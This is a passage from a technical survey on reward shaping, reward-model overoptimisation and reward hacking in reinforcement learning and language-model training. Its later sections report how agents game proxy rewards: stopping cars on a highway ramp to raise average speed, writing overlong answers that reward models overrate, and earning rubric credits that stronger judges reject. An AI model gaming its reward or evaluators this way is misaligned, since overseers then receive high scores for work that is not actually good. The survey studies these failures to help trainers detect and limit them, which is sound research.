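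From C or E the goal is one step away, so both are worth 1. B and D are worth 0.9, and A is worth 0.81. Suppose the small agent's value function is right everywhere except at D, which it rates at 0.5. The larger agent then receives:

| Move | Bonus | True reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.90 − 0.81 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.90 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C to goal | 0 − 1.00 = −1 | 1 | 0 |
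| B back to A | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.90 = −0.17 | 0 | −0.17 |
| A to D | 0.9 × 0.50 − 0.81 = −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| D to E | 0.9 × 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| E to goal | 0 − 1.00 = −1 | 1 | 0 |

Where the small agent's values are right, a good move scores 0 and a bad one scores less, so the larger agent can tell them apart without first reaching the goal. The error at D makes a good move look bad, but the next move's score cancels the penalty. The discounted total for the route through D is −0.36 + 0.9 × 0.40 + 0 = 0, the same as for the route through B. An agent that has tried the first half of the route but not the second will avoid D for a while, so the error can slow learning, but it doesn't change which routes are best.

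The totals in the table are δ_t, the step-by-step change that PPO uses to assign credit, computed with the small agent's value function. Shaping is closely related to giving the agent a better starting estimate. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows this for learners that keep an estimate of the return for every action in every state. A learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potential added to its estimates.

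When γ is 1, potential-based shaping can help train a language model only if the algorithm credits individual steps or tokens. If each answer gets a single reward, as in ordinary GRPO, the bonuses for any complete answer add up to minus the potential of the prompt. All answers to the prompt then get the same total bonus, which cancels out of the advantage.

### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers which policy is best but not how long the agent will take to find it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by steering the agent away from the useful part of the environment.

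Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials on the lava grid. One was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the length of the shortest safe path. These are the results over ten runs each, for the agent with the wider of two fields of view:

| Bonus | Average success rate during training | Final success rate | Early episodes that ended in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 22.5% |
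| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 28.9% |

The shortest-path potential led the agent to the opening, which it otherwise had trouble finding. The straight-line potential was no better than no bonus. Its success rates were lower, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Both potentials leave the best policy unchanged.

The extra deaths come from setting the potential to zero in terminal states. Both potentials were negative everywhere else, so falling into the lava raised the potential and gave the agent a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava but only about 0.12 for the best step forward. The bonuses still cancel over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent responds to the rewards from single steps. A value function that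 is positive everywhere would avoid this problem, because ending the episode would then lower the potential and give the agent a penalty.

Limits on episode length weaken the guarantee. If an episode stops before it reaches a terminal state, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains, and it depends on the agent's state at the cutoff. As *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) notes, maximising the shaped reward is then no longer the same as maximising the true one. On the lava grid the difference was small, because γ was 0.99 and the limit was 324 steps, which makes γ^T about 0.04. With γ at 1 the term would not shrink, so a language model could gain from being cut off at the token limit in a promising-looking position, unless the trainers set the potential to zero there too.

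The agent's own network is also an approximation. On the grid with a wall instead of lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave the agent a narrower view. All ten runs without a bonus learned the task, but three of ten with the shortest-path potential never did. In the failed runs, an episode of looping collected more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than one that reached the goal (2.1). The researchers suspected the cause was a small bonus that this potential adds at every step far from the goal. They turned it into a small penalty by adding a constant to the potential, but two of ten runs still failed.

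The cause is unknown. One possibility is that the potential depends on the agent's position on the full map, which the agent can't see, so its value function can't learn to account for the bonuses. The same problem could arise whenever the small network has information that the larger agent lacks.

### Learning the bonus

A network can learn a potential from very little experience. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, let a controller act at random and trained a network to predict, from each state, how soon the reward would come. They used its output as the potential and steadily reduced the bonus to zero during training. The bonus helped in their largest test environment.

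Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, optimised the reward network directly for fast learning. In each round, their program made 16 randomly altered copies of the network and trained a new agent with each copy. It then moved the network's weights toward the copies whose agents had solved the task in the fewest steps. They tried four kinds of reward, where r is the true reward:

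| Variant | Reward the agent receives | Does the theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive potential | r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Yes |
| Exclusive potential | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | No, the true reward is missing |
| Additive non-potential | r + Φ(s′) | No |
| Exclusive non-potential | Φ(s′) | No |

On each of four control tasks, at least one variant trained agents much faster than the true reward alone. The additive potential variant was a dependable default but often did no better than ordinary training. The additive non-potential variant has no guarantee, but agents trained with it never failed completely and often learned faster.

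The exclusive potential variant, which omits the true reward, was more likely to fail. This may be because the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only those at the two ends of an episode. If the potential is zero in terminal states, every policy that finishes gets the same return, so the agent has nothing to maximise.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, agents trained with the non-potential variants learned fastest but levelled off at a score of about 3,000. The program counted the task as solved at that score, so the search gave no advantage to networks that could train agents beyond it. On two other tasks, with some variants, agents using a learning algorithm that was not part of the search first improved and then got worse. Ferreira and colleagues suggest stopping early when this happens. The search also requires training at least 800 agents (fifty rounds with 16 copies),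 which makes sense only if many later agents will use the reward network.

Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, avoid a separate search by training the reward network alongside the agent. Their reward network is itself a reinforcement learning agent. It observes the state and the main agent's action, and its own "action" is the bonus it pays. It learns to choose bonuses that lead the main agent to earn more true reward. The main agent receives

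$$r_{\mathrm{true}} + \beta_s\, r_{\mathrm{bonus}}$$

where the weight β_s worked best at around 0.2 or 0.3. At first the bonuses are random, which pushes the main agent to try different things. In a task where a car has to climb to a flag, the assistant was paying more for positions near the flag by step 100,000.

The method had a higher average score over training than six others on eight of ten tasks in which the agent received a reward only for success. On one of these, in which a four-legged robot had to walk a set distance, the method scored 67.8 and the best alternative scored 9.6. The assistant helped more when Ma and colleagues used it only in the first half of training than when they used it only in the second.

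According to the paper, the assistant adds no new objective because it trains only on the true reward. But its bonus is not a difference of potentials, so the theorem doesn't protect the main agent if the assistant learns badly. The paper gives no proof that the two agents converge, and it warns that the assistant could interfere with the main agent when the true reward is already informative.

An earlier run can also help without supplying any reward. Rahman and Xue (2023), in *Accelerating Policy Gradient by Estimating Value Function from Prior Computation*, use its value function as part of the baseline in the policy gradient:

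$$b(s) = (1 - w)\,V_{\mathrm{new}}(s) + w\,V_{\mathrm{earlier}}(s)$$

When the new task differs from the earlier one, the weight w falls as training continues and the agent's own value function improves. A baseline that doesn't depend on the chosen action leaves the average gradient unchanged, so a poor value function adds noise but doesn't change the goal. When the earlier run was on the same task, the agent reached a high score in 2 million steps instead of 8 million. The 2 million steps don't include the earlier run, and Rahman and Xue took the value function from the best of several earlier runs. When the earlier task was standing and the new one was running, the gain was small but consistent.

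### Paying for novelty

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a small network to encourage exploration. One network has random weights that never change, and a second learns to predict the first one's output on the states the agent visits. The prediction error is larger in unfamiliar states, so it can serve as a bonus for novelty. The method was the first to beat the average human score in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Earlier agents had failed at the game because it requires a long series of correct actions before the first points.

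This bonus does change the goal. It depends on how familiar a state is, so a detour through new rooms can earn more reward than a direct route to the points. The distortion fades as the second network learns, but only for states the agent keeps visiting. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, random network distillation did best on the car task but scored only 6.7 on the walking task.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes two ways to remove such distortions. One converts the novelty bonus into a form that does not change which policy is best, and the other reduces the bonus to zero by the end of training.

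### Amplifying the verifier's own update

In On-Policy Reverse Distillation (OPRD), the method of Park and colleagues, the verifier alone determines the agent's reward. The small model's policy shift adds no bonus to that reward and only makes some parts of the resulting update larger.

The method works on the agent's logits. For a token y_t with advantage A_t, the verifier's reward pushes the logits z_t in the direction

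$$g_t = A_t \, \nabla_{z_t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

The method then subtracts the small model's logits before its reinforcement learning from those after it, centres the result on zero and scales it to length 1. This gives a direction d_t. The part of g_t that lies along d_t is its projection, u_t d_t, where u_t is the dot product of the two vectors. OPRD enlarges only this part:

$$\tilde g_t = g_t + \lambda\, u_t\, d_t, \qquad u_t = d_t^{\top} g_t$$

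Suppose the agent gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It picks the second, and the answer turns out to be correct, with an advantage of 1. The small model's training had raised the second token's logit, lowered the first token's by the same amount and left the third alone. With λ at 0.5, the updates are:

| Token | Probability | Verifier's update | OPRD's update |
|---|---|---|---|
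| First | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Second (chosen) | 0.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

If the answer had been wrong, with an advantage of −1, all the signs would be reversed, and OPRD would push the agent away from the small model's preferred token more strongly than the verifier's reward alone would. The small model determines which differences between tokens get extra weight, but the direction of the push still comes from the verifier.

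OPRD preserves stationary points, where the update is zero and learning stops. It multiplies the part of g_t along d_t by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. Since 1 + λ is not zero, the new update is zero exactly when the original one is. But an agent that imitates a small model or trains on that model's shift can keep changing even when the verifier's reward alone would produce no update.

However, the result holds only for the logits at each token of a fixed answer. All tokens share the same network weights, and their effects on a weight can cancel. Suppose one token pushes a weight by +1 and another by −1, so the weight doesn't change. If the first token's update lies along the small model's direction and the second's is at right angles to it, OPRD turns the pushes into +1.5 and −1, and the weight changes. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't extend to the network's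 weights.

In one experiment, only updates that agreed with the small model's shift were amplified, which the proof also allows. Scores rose quickly at first, then began to fall as the answers grew toward the maximum length. Both the verifier's updates and the shift favoured longer answers, and amplifying only their agreement strengthened this tendency. Amplifying only updates that opposed the shift brought scores close to zero. The standard method amplifies agreeing updates from the start and gradually phases in amplification of opposing ones over the first 30 to 75 updates, depending on the task.

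Park and colleagues compared OPRD with GRPO, with imitation of the small model, and with a method that combines imitation and the verifier's reward. The table gives average scores over five checkpoints during training:

| Task | Small model → agent | Small model's score | GRPO | Imitation | Imitation and verifier | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4B → 8B | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 44.0 | 51.9 |
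| Logic and text puzzles | 4B → 8B | 44.7 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 44.4 | 55.2 |
| Programming | 8B → 14B | 38.2 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 36.3 | 40.1 |
| Visual tasks with tools | 3B → 7B | 67.7 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 67.5 |

Agents trained with OPRD reached the small model's level in 33% to 67% fewer updates than with GRPO, and then kept improving. On one kind of logic puzzle, a small model that solved only 29% of the problems helped an agent reach about 88%. The small model's influence faded without a schedule, because the verifier's updates became closer to perpendicular to the small model's direction as training went on, which left less to amplify.

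Each update took about 12% longer than with GRPO and used about 10% more peak memory. The savings also don't count the training of the small model. The mathematics teacher was trained for 75 updates, which might equal about 37 updates of the agent because the teacher is half its size. The method therefore saves the most when trainers already have the small model or can use it for several agents.

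OPRD can also combine several small models. Park and colleagues trained four 4-billion-parameter specialists, each on a different kind of puzzle, and then trained one 8-billion-parameter agent on all four kinds. For each puzzle, OPRD used the shift of the specialist trained on that kind. The agent averaged 58.8 over training, compared with 47.7 for reinforcement learning on the same mixture and 43.1 for imitation of the specialists. It beat each specialist at that specialist's task and reached their average level with 55% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone.

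In the three-task comparison that included Direct-OPD, OPRD averaged 60.8, which is 23 points above Direct-OPD and almost 12 above the artificial teacher of Yu and colleagues. Neither of those methods uses a verifier when training the large agent, so part of the gap reflects the extra information OPRD gets. GRPO is a fairer comparison because it uses the same verifier, and OPRD beat it by about 15 points. The next-best method, at 54.2, mixes the small model's answers with the agent's own early in training.

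Park and colleagues ran all of these comparisons themselves. They also tested whether the policy shift was the best direction to amplify, and the agent learned faster with it than with the direction imitation would have taken.

Because OPRD only enlarges updates that already exist, it can't help when every attempt in a group fails. In one experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent gave mostly invalid answers to logic puzzles. The agent learned faster with OPRD than with GRPO but stayed below 20%, while imitating an 8-billion-parameter teacher brought it to 40.5%. Park and colleagues suggest a short period of imitation first, until the agent succeeds often enough to learn from the verifier's reward.

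The policy shift can also contain changes that have nothing to do with solving the task. On a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, the small model's answers became much shorter during its reinforcement learning, so the shift strongly favoured short answers. The agent's answers quickly became shorter, and its score stalled at 52.5%, below GRPO's. The researchers then measured the shift from the small model's checkpoint at step 30, after most of the shortening had happened, and the agent reached 89.5%.

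## How far the agent can be trained against the reward

Potential-based shaping and OPRD both keep the true reward in the training loop. Without it, the agent trains on the reward network's score alone, and the trainers have to decide when to stop. The true reward usually rises at first, then levels off and falls, while the network's score keeps climbing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. How soon the fall begins depends on the reward network's size, the number of comparisons it learned from and perhaps the agent's size.

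### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Some of the gain in proxy reward is illusory from the start. Suppose a reward model's score s is the true reward R plus an independent random error Z that averages zero. High-scoring answers tend to be good, but they also tend to be the ones with lucky errors. If R and Z are normally distributed and the average true reward is μ, answers with score s have an average true reward of

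$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s] = \mu + (s - \mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true reward and the error in the smaller network's score have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real, so an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. If the error has a quarter of the true reward's variance, 1.6 of the 2 points are real. This effect is called regressional Goodhart.

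Random error of this kind cannot explain a fall in the true reward. If half of any gain in the proxy reward is real, an answer that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that the true reward would always rise with the proxy reward if such error were the only problem. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the agent changes.

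The agent's score can rise while its answers get worse when it starts to write answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answers in the comparisons were usually the better ones. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, which might hold up to 300 words and fail at 2,000. The agent's score then keeps rising after its answers have become too long. Gao and colleagues expect this effect, called extremal Goodhart, to cause most of the fall in answer quality in their experiments. In other experiments in the same setting, they had seen agents write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

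Rare but enormous errors in the proxy reward could also do damage, even with a KL penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. For example, if one answer in a million has an error of +1,000, an agent that learns to give such answers once in a thousand attempts raises its average proxy reward by about 1. Its KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, and its other answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, an agent can earn unlimited proxy reward with almost no divergence and be no more useful than before training. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise the true reward without limit.

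They then tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens found only text that a 7-billion-parameter chat model would almost never write. Producing the best of these strings 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Rare, enormous errors are therefore unlikely to cause the fall with reward models like these. However, Kwa and colleagues doubt that real errors are independent of the true reward, and the length example shows how the two can be linked.

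### Measuring the whole curve

Gao and colleagues worked in the same setting as InstructGPT. People could not have supplied enough judgements to trace the full rise and fall of the true reward, so the researchers used the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward model, as the true reward. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold reward model always labelled the higher-scoring one as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons. The researchers used 90,000 to train the proxy reward models and the rest to test them. The proxies had from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two even smaller ones because they did little better than chance.

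Gao and colleagues then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter agent against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning with PPO, without a KL penalty, and best-of-n sampling, in which the proxy chose among n answers. For best-of-n, they calculated the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10.0 nats for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that this is an upper limit, and the true value can be lower. For example, if the agent always gave the same answer, choosing among 1,000 copies would change nothing and the divergence would be zero.

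One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten attempts, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold reward model at 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a muddled sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold reward model at −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold reward model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold reward model makes mistakes too, so the experiment measures how far a proxy differs from another network, not from human judgement.

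Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting agent, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural scale because doubling a small change in the agent's behaviour roughly quadruples the divergence. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β (unrelated to the KL coefficient) describes the loss that later overtakes it. Each method has its own α and β.

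The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

As an illustration with invented coefficients, let α be 1 and β be 0.4 in reinforcement learning. The peak is then at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5, which is a divergence of 20 nats:

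| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 81% |
| 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 | 94% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 | 95% |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 | 75% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 | 44% |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 | 0% |

The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d. At 100 nats it is therefore more than twice as high as when the real reward peaked, but more than half of the real gain has been lost.

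The top of the curve is fairly flat. At c times the peak distance, the formula for reinforcement learning gives c(1 − log c) of the peak gain, whatever α and β are. An agent that stops at half the peak's KL divergence therefore gets 95% of the maximum gain, and one that stops at twice the peak's divergence gets 92%. Stopping too early loses slightly less than stopping too late by the same factor, and it uses less compute.

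Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred the agent's summaries to those in the dataset. However, a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence that true reward rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

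### What moves the peak

The peak was higher and further out with larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for all the proxies, and β fell roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. A small change in β has a large effect because β appears inside an exponential. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises the gain by a quarter.

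More comparisons helped too, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely lowered the loss on unseen comparisons, from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones to cross the threshold, but Gao and colleagues warn that this finding contradicts some of their other internal results and may be a quirk of the setup.

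The KL penalty had no measurable benefit over stopping early. With the penalty, the agent settled at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the penalty left the gold score unchanged and raised the proxy score, which widened the gap between them. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the agent's drift, even without an explicit penalty.

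A penalty can also stop the agent too soon. In the story-writing experiments of Raychev and colleagues, the agent's peak rating stayed below 400 with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and reached 1122 with 0.002, the smallest value they tried. Across that range, the true reward was still rising as the divergence grew.

A KL budget chosen for one training method doesn't transfer to another. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, since each update starts from an agent already changed by earlier updates. Best-of-n stays close to the starting agent because its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores rather than equal divergence, the two looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

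The formula can also be used to estimate the gain from training a new reward model partway through. If each new reward model starts a fresh curve with the same coefficients, and the distances d add up, splitting a run into k equal stages adds βd log k to the final true reward. In the worked example, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain from 1.79 to 3.03. These gains are calculated, not measured, and the estimate must fail for large k, because each stage then covers only a short distance, where the formula breaks down.

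### How much more data allows

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A reward model learns from M comparisons, and the agent may move at most K nats from its starting point. Its average gain in true reward is then at most

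$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The formula follows from the fact that the best of n draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even with a perfect reading of the data, one can do no better than pick the best of those. The KL budget also limits the gain, because choosing the best of N answers takes about log N − 1 nats. The agent can gain only as much as the lower of these two limits allows.

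If one answer in a hundred is relevant, so that p is 0.01, the data allow the following:

| Comparisons | Limit set by the data (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the largest possible gain by 20%, and the next tenfold increase raises it by 14%. A larger dataset also doesn't help an agent that isn't allowed to move far enough to benefit from it. With a budget of 4 nats, comparisons beyond about the first 2,700 would not raise the largest possible gain.

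To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on datasets of increasing size, starting at 600 comparisons. On 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, they increased N in best-of-N sampling and recorded the highest average gold score reached with each proxy.

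The peak gain grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. On this curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 89% as much gain as going from 3,000 to 30,000. The curve fits from 600 comparisons upward, which is a reason to doubt that the threshold near 2,000 is general. The pattern also held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

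The square-root form is less certain. A straight line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy. For the two larger proxies, trained on clean labels, the square root fit better by a small but statistically significant margin. With either fit, each tenfold increase in data brings a modest and fairly steady improvement.

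The theory also simplifies a good deal by assuming that true rewards are independent. Under that assumption, comparing two answers gives no information about a third, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalise. The formula has to account for all of that generalisation through p. The gold scores were also not quite normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted answers that the language model had already written instead of training an agent.

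### Setting the budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend that the KL budget grow in step with log(pM). Nobody knows p in advance, but it drops out if the trainers measure one peak and work from there. Suppose that with M₀ comparisons the true reward peaks at K₀ nats. With M comparisons, the budget becomes

$$K = K_0 + \log\frac{M}{M_0}$$

If the peak is at 5.0 nats with 10,000 comparisons, the formula puts it at 5.7 nats with 20,000 and 7.3 with 100,000. For best-of-N, the reward model can choose among about ten times as many answers when it is trained on ten times as many comparisons.

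Allowing 2.3 extra nats for ten times the data may be too generous. Aouad and colleagues prove that the full gain is out of reach beyond about log(2pM) nats, but they guarantee that an agent can keep gaining only up to about log(p√(2M)). By that stricter standard, ten times the data would justify only 1.15 extra nats, or about three times as many answers. The theory also doesn't predict how much true reward an agent loses if it is trained too far, which only curves like those of Gao and colleagues can show.

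For reinforcement learning, the number of extra nats is uncertain because the method uses divergence differently. Trainers therefore need a pilot run in which a trusted judge scores a sample of the agent's answers at regular intervals. They can then stop training somewhat short of the divergence at which the judge's scores peaked, which loses little because the curve is flat near its peak. They can enforce this limit by ending the run or by adjusting the KL coefficient during training. They need a new pilot if they change the reward model or the algorithm.

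### Whether a larger agent exploits the reward more

Gao and colleagues tested whether a larger agent finds a small reward model's weaknesses sooner. They trained agents of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter reward model, then against a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger agent started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both agents peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, likewise found that larger agents gained less, using agents of 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters and a reward model of fixed size.

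Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found the opposite in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, give insulin and play an Atari game, using nine hand-written proxy rewards that each differed slightly from the true goal. The largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task. Larger agents typically earned more proxy reward, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward.

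In four of those five cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the agent reached a certain size. In one, the agent controlled some of the cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal included short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small agents merged and slowed the traffic a little. Above a certain size, agents stopped their cars on the ramp. This let the many cars already on the highway drive faster, but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change a phase transition, and it is hard to foresee because tests on smaller agents show no sign of it.

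Even a proxy that usually agrees with the true reward can cause this. In most of the environments, the two were positively correlated across the trained agent's own attempts, but agents still exploited the difference. A flawed proxy did not always do harm, however. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded an agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger agents steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points.

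Recent experiments with language models are just as mixed. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a rubric. At regular intervals, three much stronger models rechecked the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited the agent with meeting. At first, all three rejected about 39% of these new credits. By the end of training, that share had risen by about 25 percentage points, with similar increases for all three agents.

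In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, the effect of agent size depended on the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter agent reached the highest peak, but it peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter agent peaked around step 320, and the two smaller agents peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict immediately, larger agents did better.

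Other work finds that larger agents exploit the reward less. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the rate of reward hacking fell with agent size, although it was still 11.9% for a 32-billion-parameter agent under the most favourable conditions. Lambert lists larger agents among the proposed remedies for overoptimisation, along with ensembles of reward models, because larger agents can earn more reward at a smaller divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that, under direct preference optimisation, a 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately and one with 6.9 billion parameters held up much better. But in this method the model's own probabilities supply the implicit reward, so a larger agent also has a larger reward network, and the result doesn't show what happens when the reward network stays small.

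| Work | Agent sizes | Source of the reward | Larger agents exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2B and 6B | Reward models of 12M and 3B | About equally |
| Pan and colleagues | 100-fold to 10,000-fold range | Hand-written formulas | More, with five of nine proxies |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | 7B to 32B | GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | About equally |
| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B judge that reasons first | Possibly sooner |
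| Raychev and colleagues | 0.6B to 8B | 4B judge that answers at once | No sign of it |
| *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* | Up to 32B | Several reward designs | Less |

The studies may disagree partly because they compared agents at different points. Gao and colleagues compared agents at the same KL divergence, Raychev and colleagues at the same training step, and Pan and colleagues after training. If a large and a small agent peak at the same divergence but the large one gets there faster, it will look worse at every later step. Larger agents don't always diverge faster, though. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the 6-billion-parameter agent diverged more slowly than the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

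The kind of flaw probably matters more. An agent has to discover the strategy of stopping the cars on the ramp, and the small networks of Pan and colleagues, which learned from scratch, may not have been able to represent it. A language model can already write almost any text before reinforcement learning starts. If a reward model overrates long or confident answers, a 1-billion-parameter agent can exploit this as easily as a 30-billion-parameter one. If this is right, the agent's size matters when the exploit takes skill. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) supports this explanation with a coding task in which hacking appeared, along with a measurable ability to predict what the flawed evaluator would accept, only above a certain model size.

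The range of agent sizes may also have been too narrow. Gao and colleagues compared two agents that differed in size by a factor of five, and Mahmoud and colleagues covered about the same range, so either could have missed a threshold at a larger size. Gao and colleagues caution that their agents were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for agents that can.

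No experiment has varied agent size and the difficulty of the exploit separately, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Until someone tests it, a stopping point found on a small agent is a poor guide for a large one. With the reasoning judge of Raychev and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter agent peaked 190 steps earlier than the 4-billion-parameter one, so using the smaller agent's stopping point would have meant training the larger one for too long.

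## How agents exploit reward networks

When the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, the agent has usually found something specific that the reward network overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent need not intend to deceive, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, whatever the reason they score well. Agents have done this with mathematics verifiers, in a video game, on robots and in on-policy distillation. In several of these cases, the reward network was larger than the agent.

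### Verifiers that accept empty answers

The simplest way to check a mathematics answer is to have a program compare it with a reference answer by fixed rules. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used programs of this kind on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. The answers the programs accepted were almost always correct, but the programs rejected 5% to 22% of the correct answers, depending on the program and the problem set. For example, one correct answer was rejected because it gave an angle as 45° where the reference answer was π/4. On science questions, whose answers vary more in form, the programs rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

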